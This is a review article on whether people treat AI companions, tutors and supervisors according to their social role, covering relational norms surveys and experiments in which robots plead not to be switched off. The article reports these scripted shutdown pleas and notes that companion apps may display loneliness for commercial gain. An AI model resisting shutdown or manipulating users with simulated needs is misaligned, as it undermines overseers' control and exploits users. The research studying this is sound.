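# Do people treat AI systems according to the social role they play? Compassion for AI companions and obedience to AI supervisors

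## What it means to treat an AI according to its role

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to fill positions that only people used to hold. Companies offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners and tutors, and some employers use software to assign work and rate staff. An AI's social role is the position that its makers design it to fill, or describe it as filling, in relation to a person. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human–computer interaction study whether that role changes how people treat the system, and in particular whether people show it the kindness or obedience they would show a human in the same role.

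A woman who has talked with a companion app most evenings for months opens it and reads that it felt sad while she was away. She could console it, change the subject or close the app. In a warehouse, scheduling software tells a man to leave a half-finished job and start another at the far end of the building. He thinks the instruction is foolish, and could follow it, protest or ignore it. If the app were a human friend and the software a human manager, both people would know roughly what was right to do. But on the prevailing view the app feels nothing, and it is hard to say what right the software has to direct anyone. What do people do in such cases?

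### A possibility and a prediction

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) suggested in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* that people may be intuitively inclined to treat an AI in a way "consistent with the social role it has been programmed to fulfill". For example, people might respond with compassion when an AI companion simulates a need, or follow an "order" (quotation marks in the original) from an AI supervisor. They called this "one possibility" and added that there might be "some hesitation or confusion". As evidence of confusion, they cited trust experiments in which people acted as though a machine wanted money while denying that it did.

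The paper proposes research and presents no new data on AI, and its closing discussion is more sceptical than the suggestion that has drawn attention. Reinecke and colleagues expected people to largely resist norms that favour making sacrifices to care for an AI. They also thought that people might resist being under an AI's authority, or might reject the idea of an AI in such a position altogether. They guessed that the closest match with human relationships would come in common, low-stakes roles such as assistant. They called for surveys to find out, and the question was later put to 432 people in a survey.

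The suggestion and the prediction are compatible because the first is about what people feel inclined to do and the second is about what they would endorse as a norm. For care, the prediction covers only help that requires some sacrifice from the helper. The woman with the companion app can type a consoling sentence without sacrificing anything and still find it absurd that anyone should lose sleep or money over a chatbot. A test of the role hypothesis therefore has to consider how much an act demands of the person. If people stop offering comfort as soon as it requires a sacrifice, the hypothesis holds only in a weak form. The same applies to orders. Most people will move a book from one shelf to another if a machine asks them to, so their compliance reveals little about authority.

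### Relational norms among humans

The suggestion draws on a theory of relational norms, which are shared expectations about how partners in a given kind of relationship should treat each other. Brian Earp, Margaret Clark, Molly Crockett and others, building on work by the psychologist Daphne Bugental, hold that people who interact repeatedly face a few recurring coordination problems, and that societies solve them by expecting each kind of relationship to serve certain functions. Their model has four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting repayment. Hierarchy means coordinating partners with unequal authority, one of whom may direct the other. Transaction means keeping track of what each side gives and gets. Mating means finding and keeping a sexual partner. Each kind of relationship has a profile of how strongly people think it should, or should not,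 serve each function.

Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, measured these profiles. They asked 423 people, a sample that matched the United States population in age, race and gender, to rate whether each of 20 common relationships should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). They then asked 1,320 other people, without mentioning the functions, to think about one of ten relationships and rate how wrong twelve everyday acts would be within it, such as checking a phone while one's partner tells a sad story.

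The first group's profiles predicted the second group's judgments. On their own, the profiles explained about 30 per cent of the variation, while a rating of how likely the act was in real life explained 8 per cent. So the judgments reflected more than how unusual an act seemed. In a further comparison using averaged judgments, a model with the profiles explained 69 per cent of the variance, while models based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence each explained 44 per cent. *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) later corrected several reporting errors, none of which changed the conclusions.

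Pairs of relationships with similar expectations of care drew similar judgments about failures of care (a correlation of 0.50). The link was weaker for hierarchy (0.29), and people disagreed more about which relationships ought to be hierarchical. There was no link for what the 2021 study called reciprocity. Earp and colleagues suspected that they had combined tit-for-tat exchange with the mutual help of friends, and newer versions of the model replace reciprocity with transaction, which covers only the exchange. So the theory had better support for comfort than for orders even before anyone applied it to machines. The evidence also consists of Americans' judgments of mild, imaginary acts, which can differ from how people behave, since someone who thinks it wrong to refuse a reasonable order can still refuse it.

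For example, the 423 raters gave the relationship between boss and employee an average of +85 for hierarchy, +29 for reciprocity, +8 for care and −92 for mating. Raters differed widely on care, as some expected a good deal of it at work and others wanted none. Close friends have almost the reverse profile. People expect them to care for each other without keeping track of who owes what, and neither friend has authority over the other.

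An employee who refuses a reasonable order undermines the main purpose of the relationship. Between friends, the same refusal is hardly an offence, and the odd part is that one friend gave the other an order. Trained judges rated seeing the other person cry and walking away as severely damaging to care, at −88 on a scale that ended at −100. A friend who does this has failed as a friend, but an employee who finds their boss in tears might walk away out of tact.

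If AIs take the place of the friend and the boss, the role hypothesis predicts that people will comfort an AI companion that displays sadness but feel awkward about comforting an AI supervisor that displays the same sadness. It also predicts that they will follow the supervisor's instruction but see no reason to take the same instruction from the companion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) asked the question about comfort directly in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. They left open the possibility that people would find it odd to comfort even the AI friend, because people do not believe that it is sad.

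### Computers as social actors

The idea that people treat machines socially is much older than chatbots that can hold a conversation. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and several collaborators at Stanford began running standard social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported that experienced computer users applied social rules when they judged a machine's performance, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) generalised this to the formula "media equal real life" and held that it applied to everyone. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argued that people apply social rules to machines out of mindless habit, because the situation resembles one in which they normally use those rules, without believing that the machine is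 a person.

The best-known of these experiments tested politeness. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks them about it, and the original participants behaved as if this held for computers. The ten who answered on the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from the ten who used the other one.

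Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that computers that responded to their users were new in the early 1990s and no longer are. Heyselaar also raised the possibility that people now assume all computers share data with each other, so participants were being polite in both rooms. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found that adults under 30 did not show the effect while older adults did, especially those between 43 and 51, which fits the novelty explanation.

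Researchers disagree about whether the claim holds for today's chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it does, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, are still new and give far richer social cues than a desktop computer. But *One size fits all* found that people were less considerate toward robots than toward humans. Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, describe experiments by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 people worked with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Some believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was a human named Alex. Those who believed it was an AI wrote in a more demanding way, so the label alone was enough to change how people treated their partner.

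The role hypothesis is stronger than the social-actor claim. Courtesy is due to nearly everybody, whether friend, boss or stranger, so a person who is courteous to a machine may be treating it as a social being of no particular kind. Nass and colleagues took a step toward roles when they predicted that people would treat computers as teammates. But evidence for the role hypothesis has to show that people respond differently to AIs in different roles. A role-based response is behaviour toward an AI that changes with its role and matches what a human in that role would receive. It may well be weaker than the response to a human, as the GPT-4 experiments suggest, as long as it follows the same pattern across roles. If social responses fade as a technology becomes ordinary, as Heyselaar's result suggests, an experiment with a robot that is new to participants may overstate how they would respond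 after a year of living or working with it.

### Having a need or authority, and seeming to

People could treat a chatbot according to its role even if it had no needs to meet and no authority to respect. Earp and colleagues make this point in their paper on AI, in reply to the objection that none of this could apply to AI. They separate the philosophical question of whether an AI has needs or authority from the psychological question of whether people believe it does, or act as though it did. People's behaviour depends on the answer to the psychological question.

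In the relational norms model, a need is something a being requires for at least a minimum of well-being, and well-being normally involves feeling. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems feel nothing, but acknowledge that others disagree. A system may still require electricity or data to reach its goals, but a message about loneliness does not express that kind of requirement. It is a simulated need, a display of sadness, pain, loneliness or fear that may have no feeling behind it but can still move people.

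Authority is a harder case because it is a relation between people and has limits. An army commander can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't decide how many video games she plays at home. Within those limits, an order creates an obligation. Some philosophers think it does so only if whoever gives the order can take moral responsibility for it. If they are right, an AI supervisor probably has no authority of its own. Earp and colleagues compare it to a small child who gives orders to her older siblings, who may play along but would do nothing wrong by refusing. Yet people can feel bound even where no such authority exists. If an AI teacher explains well and then tells the pupils to hand in their homework, they may feel that they ought to, and their parents may agree.

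An observer cannot tell the sibling who plays along from the one who feels obliged, since both do what the child said. Earp and colleagues raise the possibility that users of companion apps are also taking part in a kind of fiction. A person who consoles a chatbot and denies that it feels anything may be no more confused than someone who weeps at a film. Because compliance alone does not show how seriously a person takes an order, hesitation (delay, protest, partial compliance, or a stated belief at odds with the act) is worth recording separately. A person who protests and then complies has probably taken the order more seriously than one who complies with a laugh.

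### Rival explanations

Even if people console AI companions and obey AI supervisors, they may not do so because of the AI's role. Six other explanations are possible, and they apply to care and obedience to different degrees.

Human-likeness is the most obvious alternative explanation. A face, a voice or fluent talk in the first person may draw out kindness whatever the machine is for, and companion apps tend to have more of these features than scheduling software. A difference in how people treat the two could therefore come entirely from their design. Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to things, could not explain their results. Lombard and Xu instead propose an account that combines anthropomorphism with mindless habit. A fair test would keep the machine's looks and speech the same and change only its role.

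Perceived mind is the degree to which a person believes an AI can feel, plan and understand, and it matters most for care. Reinecke and colleagues observe that someone who thinks an AI friend has needs and experiences may apply norms of care differently from someone who denies it. If kindness rises and falls with that belief equally for companions and tutors, then the role explains nothing further. The two explanations can also work together, since calling a product a "friend" may lead people to believe it has feelings.

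For obedience, the rival explanation is perceived competence. Drivers follow a navigation app because they think its directions are good, not because they think it outranks them. Earp and colleagues expect an AI that performs well to acquire informal authority in this way, although they also expect people to be reluctant to hand over high-stakes decisions. Hierarchy differs from good advice when the subordinate thinks the superior is wrong, because an employee will often still carry out a human boss's instruction. If people follow an AI supervisor only when they agree with it, they are treating it as an adviser. Orders that people would rather not follow are therefore the better test of obedience.

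Nass's group favoured habit or politeness as the explanation, which should produce quick, unreflecting responses that are much the same for every role. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reviews a newer variant, in which people develop separate habits for machines through long use. People could then treat an AI companion differently from an AI supervisor without treating either as they would a human friend or boss, which would meet only half of the definition of a role-based response.

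Participants in a laboratory may also do what they think the study calls for, because they know they are being studied and want to please the experimenter. The Stanford group worked hard to limit this. Their computer referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I", and had no picture or voice. Researchers who study how people respond to a pleading or commanding robot cannot take the same precaution, because they are testing the effect of the human-like display.

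The remaining explanation is that people respond to the humans behind the AI. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) lists this among the standard readings of the early results, with the machine as an extension of its programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested it in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. All their participants had an identical interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. Two further groups also differed when the programmers were replaced by an imagined person elsewhere on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people ordinarily respond to the machine itself. The result is good evidence that people do not simply picture a programmer whenever they use a computer, but much weaker evidence about the man in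 the warehouse, whose employer installed the scheduling software and can dismiss him.

### The provider as a third party

The humans behind an AI complicate experiments, but they are also part of the user's relationship with it. The provider, meaning the company or person that builds or runs the AI, shapes how it behaves toward the user. Earp and colleagues therefore describe relationships with AI as "layered" and compare them with familiar arrangements. A patient deals with a doctor and, in the background, with an insurance company whose interests may differ from those of both. A nanny cares for a child and has some authority over the child, within the limits of a contract with the parents.

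Parents who let a nanny go will normally try to soften the loss for the child, and the nanny may have grown fond of the child too. The comparison with AI fails here, because a provider's position does not include such concern and the AI cannot supply it. Yet the provider decides how friendly or flirtatious the system is and what it costs to use, and can alter it or switch it off. When the makers of the companion app Replika released an update that stopped the chatbot from returning sexual advances, some users reported real distress. In the terms of the model, the update removed mating from a relationship that had combined it with care.

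This changes the meaning of a kind or obedient act. Providers generally gain when people keep using a product, so a companion's display of loneliness may serve a commercial purpose, and any time, money or personal information the user gives in response goes to the provider. An employer chooses an AI supervisor's goals, but a different company often wrote the software, and Earp and colleagues warn that AI can obscure which of the people involved is in control. Someone who runs an openly available model on a home computer has removed most of the provider's influence, but the man in the warehouse has no such option. He disobeys his employer if he ignores the software, so he may walk to the far end of the building without accepting a computer program as his superior.

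## A survey of norms for AI friends, teachers and supervisors

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, who raised the role hypothesis, had predicted that people would resist making sacrifices for an AI or taking orders from one. For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, they surveyed 432 adults in the United States, a sample that matched the population by gender. They asked participants to imagine the world ten years ahead and consider seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Both partners were human in one condition, while in the other, one partner was a superintelligent AI, meaning a system that consistently and greatly outperforms people. Participants rated how far each partner should, or should not, behave in line with care, hierarchy, transaction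 and mating, the four functions of the relational norms model.

### Care, romance and authority

People strongly endorsed care and mating in some human relationships, such as romance and close friendship, but often resisted the same norms when one partner was an AI. The difference was largest for romantic partners. In an earlier survey of relationships between humans by Earp and colleagues, romantic partners averaged +92 for care and +95 for mating, out of a possible +100, so the ratings could fall a long way.

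How far the ratings fell matters for the role hypothesis, but the short conference abstract in which Reinecke and colleagues published their results gives no averages. If the rating for care between friends fell from +90 to +40, people would still think that a human and an AI friend ought to care for each other, only less. If it fell to −40, they would think such care was wrong. Reinecke and colleagues also suggest that people may expect an AI to look after a human but not the reverse, though they don't report resistance to care separately for each direction. Compassion for AI companions concerns only what the human should do for the AI. A person could favour such care without believing that an AI has any welfare. In the research proposal that preceded the survey, Reinecke and Earp suggested that people may not want anyone to use an AI friend to practise behaviour that would be wrong toward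 a human.

Participants thought that the human should have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even where a human in that position would normally have less. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher. This differs greatly from the norm for human teachers and students. When Earp and colleagues grouped human relationships by their norms, the teacher-student relationship fell in the same cluster as boss-employee and parent-young child relationships, where authority is most unequal. Participants apparently thought an AI could teach without the higher rank that teachers usually have.

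This is the survey's strongest evidence against the role hypothesis, because authority over students is a large part of a teacher's role. It also counts against the idea that competence alone is enough for authority, at least in what people endorse. The AI was described as far more capable than any human teacher, yet participants did not want it to outrank the student. However, Reinecke and colleagues do not name the exceptions implied by "nearly all", and they do not report a separate result for an AI supervisor, the case the role hypothesis mentions.

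Each of the four functions and each of the seven relationships carried over to AI only partly. People therefore do not simply apply human norms to machines, but they might still think that a human owes more care to an AI friend than to an AI shop assistant. The published results do not settle this, because they compare each AI only with a human in the same role.

### Measuring the gap

Reinecke and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which measures how far apart two sets of ratings are, for two of the norms that hardly differed. It is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which show the share of each group that gave each rating or a lower one. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

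Suppose ten people rate whether someone should comfort a sad human friend. One answers 0, three answer +50 and six answer +100. Ten other people rate whether someone should comfort a sad AI friend. Two answer −100, one answers −50, three answer 0, two answer +50 and two answer +100. The running totals for these invented ratings are as follows.

| Rating | Human friend: share at or below | AI friend: share at or below | Gap |
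|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| −50 | 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 0.50 |
| +50 | 40% | 80% | 0.40 |
| +100 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The K-S statistic is 0.50, which is the gap between the two groups at the midpoint of the scale: six of the ten people who considered an AI friend did not endorse comforting it, compared with one of the ten who considered a human. Earp and colleagues used this measure in the original study because many of their ratings did not form a bell curve, and averages would have hidden the differences in shape. For example, if everyone in one group answers 0 while the other group splits evenly between −100 and +100, both averages are 0, but the K-S statistic is 0.50.

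The first reported value is 0.08, for romantic behaviour between teacher and student. This means the running totals for the human and AI versions differed by at most 8 percentage points at any point on the scale. Both groups rejected such behaviour, but possibly for different reasons. People could reject a romance between a student and an AI teacher because they apply the ordinary norm for teachers or because they reject romance with any AI, so the similarity is weak evidence that the norm for teachers carried over.

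The second value is 0.15, for transaction between romantic partners. The running totals never differed by more than 15 percentage points, a modest difference in the relationship where people otherwise distinguished most sharply between humans and AI. Again, people could have given similar ratings for different reasons. They may judge score-keeping between human lovers by its effect on affection, and score-keeping with an AI by whether the AI can benefit from anything. Reinecke and colleagues do not give K-S values for the norms that did differ, so we cannot tell how much larger those gaps were.

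Both results had a corrected p-value of 1.00. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same distribution of opinions. A high p-value means that chance could easily account for the gap, but it doesn't show that there is no gap. The gap of 0.50 in the invented example is very large, yet it would be "non-significant" because each group has only ten people. With groups that small, the standard calculation gives a p-value of about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

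The Bonferroni correction makes a p-value of 1.00 even less informative. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, because researchers who run many tests will find some gaps by luck. Seven relationships and four functions make at least 28 comparisons, so an original p-value of 0.04, which would be significant in a single test, becomes 1.00. Reinecke and colleagues do not report the size of their groups. If the 432 people divided evenly between the two conditions and all of them rated every relationship, a gap of about 0.13 would be significant in a single test. A gap of 0.15 would therefore be significant if tested alone, but a gap of 0.08 would not.

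Showing that two sets of responses are the same takes a different kind of test. Researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used this test in a group game where 236 people chose how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. One member of each group was a computer program labelled "human" or "AI". The label made no significant difference to contributions. The researchers set a limit of 5 tokens in either direction and estimated a difference of 0.4 tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 tokens fewer for the AI label to 2.95 more. The whole interval lay within the limit, so the contributions counted as equivalent to within 5 tokens. They had not registered the test in advance, so it is less secure than a planned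 one. A survey of relational norms could use the same approach, for instance by deciding beforehand that a K-S gap below 0.10 counts as agreement.

### An imagined superintelligence

Reinecke and Earp chose to ask about a superintelligent partner rather than current chatbots because AI was improving so quickly. They also expected people to be wary of powerful AI, especially in a dominant position, for fear that it might replace or even exterminate humans. This makes the hierarchy result hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to grant authority to a superintelligence may be worried about superintelligence in particular, and may not object when a present-day tutoring program tells them to redo an exercise.

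People might care less about a superintelligent AI because a being that surpasses humans at everything may seem to need no comfort from them, while a chatbot that says it is lonely at least appears to need some. But people may also be readier to believe that a superintelligence has feelings, which could make them care more. Reinecke and colleagues measured whether participants feared AI in social roles, whether they thought relationships with AI were "real", and how much sentience and autonomy they attributed to AI. They do not report how these answers related to the ratings, so we cannot separate the influence of an AI's role from that of perceived mind.

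### Users and people in other countries

*Servant by default?* (2023) reports a survey of 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa. They saw the relationship more as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. This fits the American preference for human authority, but it also fits the role hypothesis, because companies sell these products as assistants.

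Users of AI companions can hold quite different expectations. In interviews for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), one woman described a role-played date during which her AI partner chatted happily with another character who approached them. She felt that a romantic partner "should've been loyal and committed". She expected the AI to follow a norm of romance, but her complaint doesn't show what she thought she owed it in return. Other users doubted whether their relationships were legitimate at all.

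A survey from Japan suggests that a machine's role affects how much people distinguish it from a human. *Perceived human-robot relational structures* (Kubota, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) asked 510 people which of nine diagrams of who contributes what to whom best represented their ideal relationship with a cleaner or a counsellor. For a human cleaner, people chose an equal exchange more often than expected. For a machine-like robot cleaner, they leaned toward diagrams in which the robot contributed more or served the respondent's own goal. For counsellors, the choices did not differ significantly between a human, a human-like robot and a machine-like one, though this does not prove that people's preferences were the same.

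Kubota and colleagues also asked what relationship people would expect to form after the machine or person made a remark. A cleaner, for example, might offer to do anything to help, say that it would be happy to receive praise, or ask for help with the difficult parts. These remarks strongly affected the answers, while appearance had no significant effect. There was weaker evidence that role also affected them. So a robot's stated wishes may shape the relationship people expect more than its job does. However, respondents had to choose one of the nine diagrams and could not say that they wanted no relationship with the machine.

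None of these studies repeats the American survey with the same functions and roles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that direct cross-cultural studies of people's wishes for AI are still scarce. They analysed open-ended answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries and found outright disagreement over how human-like an AI should be. Norms for human relationships also vary between countries. Earp and colleagues cite research in which people in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider circle of people than those in New Haven, Connecticut, did. A survey in Mysore might therefore find different norms for human relationships, and a different gap between those norms and the norms for AI.

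### Stated norms and conduct

Even a perfect survey of norms would record only what people say should happen. Reinecke and Earp give the example of someone who professes to believe in equality between the sexes but feels distressed when women act independently. They recommend measuring behaviour too, for instance by comparing how people talk to human and AI companions.

*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between how people described AI and how they wrote to it. It draws on three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, whose work includes interpreting interviews. In a 45-minute session, participants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and develop research questions. Afterwards they chose pictures that represented AI for them and discussed the experience as a group.

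Gulay and colleagues use the term "relational dissonance" for a mismatch between how people describe their relationship with an AI and how they treat it. One participant compared AI to a car, spoke of the need to master "this tool" and dismissed it as "just a glorified chatbot", but wrote "Excellent work!" in the chat. Another participant thanked the system, and a third complimented its choice of words. Some participants wrote that they were surprised to see colleagues "humanize the agents".

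The mismatch was far from universal. Gulay and colleagues identify seven people who exchanged positive feedback with the AI and class seven others as "directors", who gave instructions without such feedback. They still conclude that people cannot use these systems purely as tools in this kind of work, partly because they count a director's efforts to stay in control as a way of relating to the AI. By that standard, almost anything a participant typed would support the conclusion. The chat logs support a narrower claim, that some people who call AI a tool write to it as they might write to a colleague. The setting may have encouraged this, since the recruitment poster advertised a study of "Human-AI Relational Dynamics" and the task instructions told participants to work "in partnership with your AI".

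The way the researchers handled authority was closer to the norms in the American survey. Several began by telling the system that it was an experienced or excellent researcher, then gave it orders and corrected its work. Gulay and colleagues classed 14 of the 22 as mainly directing or training the AI. Like the survey participants who imagined an AI teacher, they kept authority over the AI even when they gave it an expert's role.

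The warmth in the logs is harder to compare with the survey's findings on care, because the researchers gave up nothing by praising and thanking the systems, and the systems had not shown a need that anyone could meet.

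## Robots that ask not to be switched off

Researchers can test whether people care about a robot by giving them its off switch and having the robot ask them not to use it. The robot displays a need that the person can meet by doing nothing. Two experiments, from 2007 and 2018, established this method. Both date from a time when a hidden experimenter had to control what the robot said.

### A talking cat and a dial

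For *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues recruited 49 people, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each participant sat between a dial and an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot cat with a voice and a face that could look happy, surprised, angry or sad. The participant and the robot worked together for eight minutes on Mastermind, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours. Bartneck and colleagues varied the robot's intelligence by making its suggestions good or poor, and its agreeableness by having it either ask politely if it could make a suggestion or insist that it was its turn.

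Before the game, participants read that the study aimed to develop the robot's personality. They also read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the game ended, the experimenter ordered them by walkie-talkie from another room to switch it off. The robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back. Nobody urged the participants on, and they could have left the robot running.

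All of the participants switched the robot off. The analysis covers 38 people. It leaves out the first seven, who were given the same puzzle several times because of a software fault, and four others whose sessions went wrong. Bartneck and colleagues timed each person from the order until the dial reached "off". The average was 34.5 seconds for the intelligent and agreeable robot, 17.7 for the agreeable but unintelligent one, 15.3 for the intelligent but disagreeable one, and 11.8 for the one that was neither. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of the delay came before people began to turn it.

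Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for intelligence barely reached the threshold (p = 0.048). Bartneck and colleagues advised "great care" with the results. Only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied widely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their average time runs from about 15 to 54 seconds.

A radio report from GBH (2013) describes what people did in that time. One woman told the robot, "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" and then didn't. Bartneck recalled people apologising to the robot and explaining that they had to switch it off, but still not doing it. The report compares the experimenter to the authority figure in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, but the published paper describes no comparable pressure on participants.

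Bartneck and colleagues concluded that intelligent robots seem more alive. They reasoned that people feel they owe something to a robot that has helped them, and that switching it off can only wrong it if it is to some degree alive. However, their only measure of how alive the robot seemed was how long people delayed switching it off. A debt to a helper is also closer to a transaction than to care. The robot's agreeableness fits the idea of a debt less well, because the polite robot's suggestions were no better than the insistent robot's.

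### A humanoid robot that objected

The iCat begged in every condition, so the experiment could not show what difference the begging made. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For some, the robot was sociable, saying that it looked forward to its birthday and claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. For others, it was purely functional, recording each answer and moving on.

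A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch off the robot if they liked. In half the sessions, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared the light would not come back.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this objection left the robot on, and the other 30 tried to switch it off. Of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent, one left it on. The style of the earlier conversation made no significant difference to the choice. The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in writing, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Most of these reasons concern the robot's supposed feelings or wishes, which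 makes them the best evidence of care in either experiment.

The delays differed from the pattern in Eindhoven. People who switched off an objecting robot took an average of 14.4 seconds after a functional conversation and 6.2 seconds after a sociable one. When the robot did not object, the averages were 4.3 and 5.1 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to delay people most. They suggest that an emotional outburst after ten minutes of dry talk conflicted with people's impression of the robot, so they needed time to make sense of it, while people who had already heard about the robot's birthday were used to such remarks. People liked the sociable robot more and, as a result, felt somewhat more stress afterwards, but liking it did not make them slower to switch it off.

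These results do not favour the role hypothesis. If people treated a robot that chats about itself as a companion and one that records answers as a tool, they should have spared the sociable robot more often, or at least hesitated longer before switching it off. But the test is indirect, because Horstmann and colleagues changed only how the robot talked and never described it as a friend or an assistant. The delays also exclude everyone who left the robot on, who may have been the most affected by its plea.

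### What a delay measures

The delay is the time a person takes to switch off the robot, measured from either the instruction or the plea that follows it. Researchers have treated a long delay as a sign that the robot seems alive or that people feel empathy for it, but other things can lengthen the delay too. The Eindhoven measurement included the time the robot spent begging, so someone who politely let it finish would have looked the same as someone in moral difficulty. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after the objection had ended. People took four or five seconds to switch off their silent robots, which gives a rough baseline.

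Surprise is the best-supported alternative explanation. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), 106 students in Hungary worked with a Nao robot that finally asked them not to turn it off because it was afraid of the dark. They took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide. Őrsi's doctoral thesis, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, adds that even the quickest group averaged 8 seconds. In interviews afterwards, 51 people mentioned surprise, 27 uncertainty and 26 fear, while 10 dismissed the machine as just a robot. None of the students had met a humanoid robot before, which probably explains some of the surprise.

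People who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. Őrsi and colleagues could not tell whether these people left it on because it seemed frightened or because they froze.

Participants may also have doubted what the experimenter wanted. Someone who hears a robot object to an instruction can reasonably suspect that the objection is the real test. In the German experiment, the instruction itself was unclear. When participants rated whether it had been a request (1) or a free choice (5), their answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely. So some were weighing the robot's plea against what they took to be a human's request, while others thought the experimenter did not mind either way.

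A plea can also look like a malfunction, especially if the robot has talked only about the task. A person who thinks the robot has broken down might wait for someone to fix it. Neither Horstmann's list of reasons nor Őrsi's list of emotions has a category for suspected malfunction. The closest responses came from the two Germans who feared doing something wrong and a Hungarian who said, "I was afraid of ruining it."

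A further condition could help separate sympathy from surprise. When the person reaches for the button, the robot could say something just as unexpected that expresses no need, such as a weather forecast. If people waited as long as they do after a plea to stay on, the delay would be weak evidence of compassion. None of the three experiments included such a condition.

### The robot's plea and the human's order

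When a human has ordered the shutdown, participants must choose between obeying the human and granting the robot's request to stay on. If most people switch the robot off, they may have little compassion for it or a strong sense that they should do as the experimenter says.

All 38 participants in Eindhoven switched the robot off when ordered to. In Germany, where participants were only told that they could switch it off, 30 per cent of those who heard the plea left it on. The order alone does not seem to explain this difference, because Őrsi and colleagues also told their participants before the task to turn the robot off at the end, and 35 of the 106 (33 per cent) did not do so when it objected. If people in Eindhoven had been equally willing to disobey, the chance that all 38 would obey would have been less than one in a million.

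Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted responses. In Hungary, the experimenter stayed in the room behind a partition, and participants who said they did not know what to do were grouped with those who refused. The experimenter then assured them that turning the robot off would not harm it, and they turned it off. In Eindhoven, the same uncertainty would probably have appeared as a long delay. The abstract of Őrsi's thesis describes a third of participants as "ignoring the human instruction", which is too strong if some of them were only asking for guidance.

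Őrsi and colleagues also varied the participant's position relative to the robot, which makes theirs the most direct test of role among these experiments. Some participants supervised the robot as it crossed a board of tiles, allowing or forbidding each step. Others worked with it as equals who guided each other, and a third group only talked to it. Ten of the 35 supervisors left the robot on, compared with 13 of the 38 equals and 12 of the 33 who only talked, so position made no significant difference to the choice. It did affect speed, as supervisors were quicker to refuse the plea and slower to accept it. This may be because people find it easier to overrule a robot they have just directed, or because the supervisors had talked with the robot least.

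People's beliefs about robots also seem to matter. Among Horstmann's participants with strongly negative attitudes toward robots, the objection did not significantly change how long they took to switch the robot off. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola in which people who saw the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. This fits the explanation based on perceived mind.

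These experiments can't fully establish that people respond to a robot's role, because a human game partner can't be switched off for comparison. Still, all 38 people in Eindhoven permanently erased the robot's memory and personality when told to over a walkie-talkie, which nobody would do to a human partner. They had little to lose by leaving it on, except perhaps the experimenter's approval. At most, the robot received a much weaker version of the concern due to a person.

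### Recent work on shutdowns and pleas

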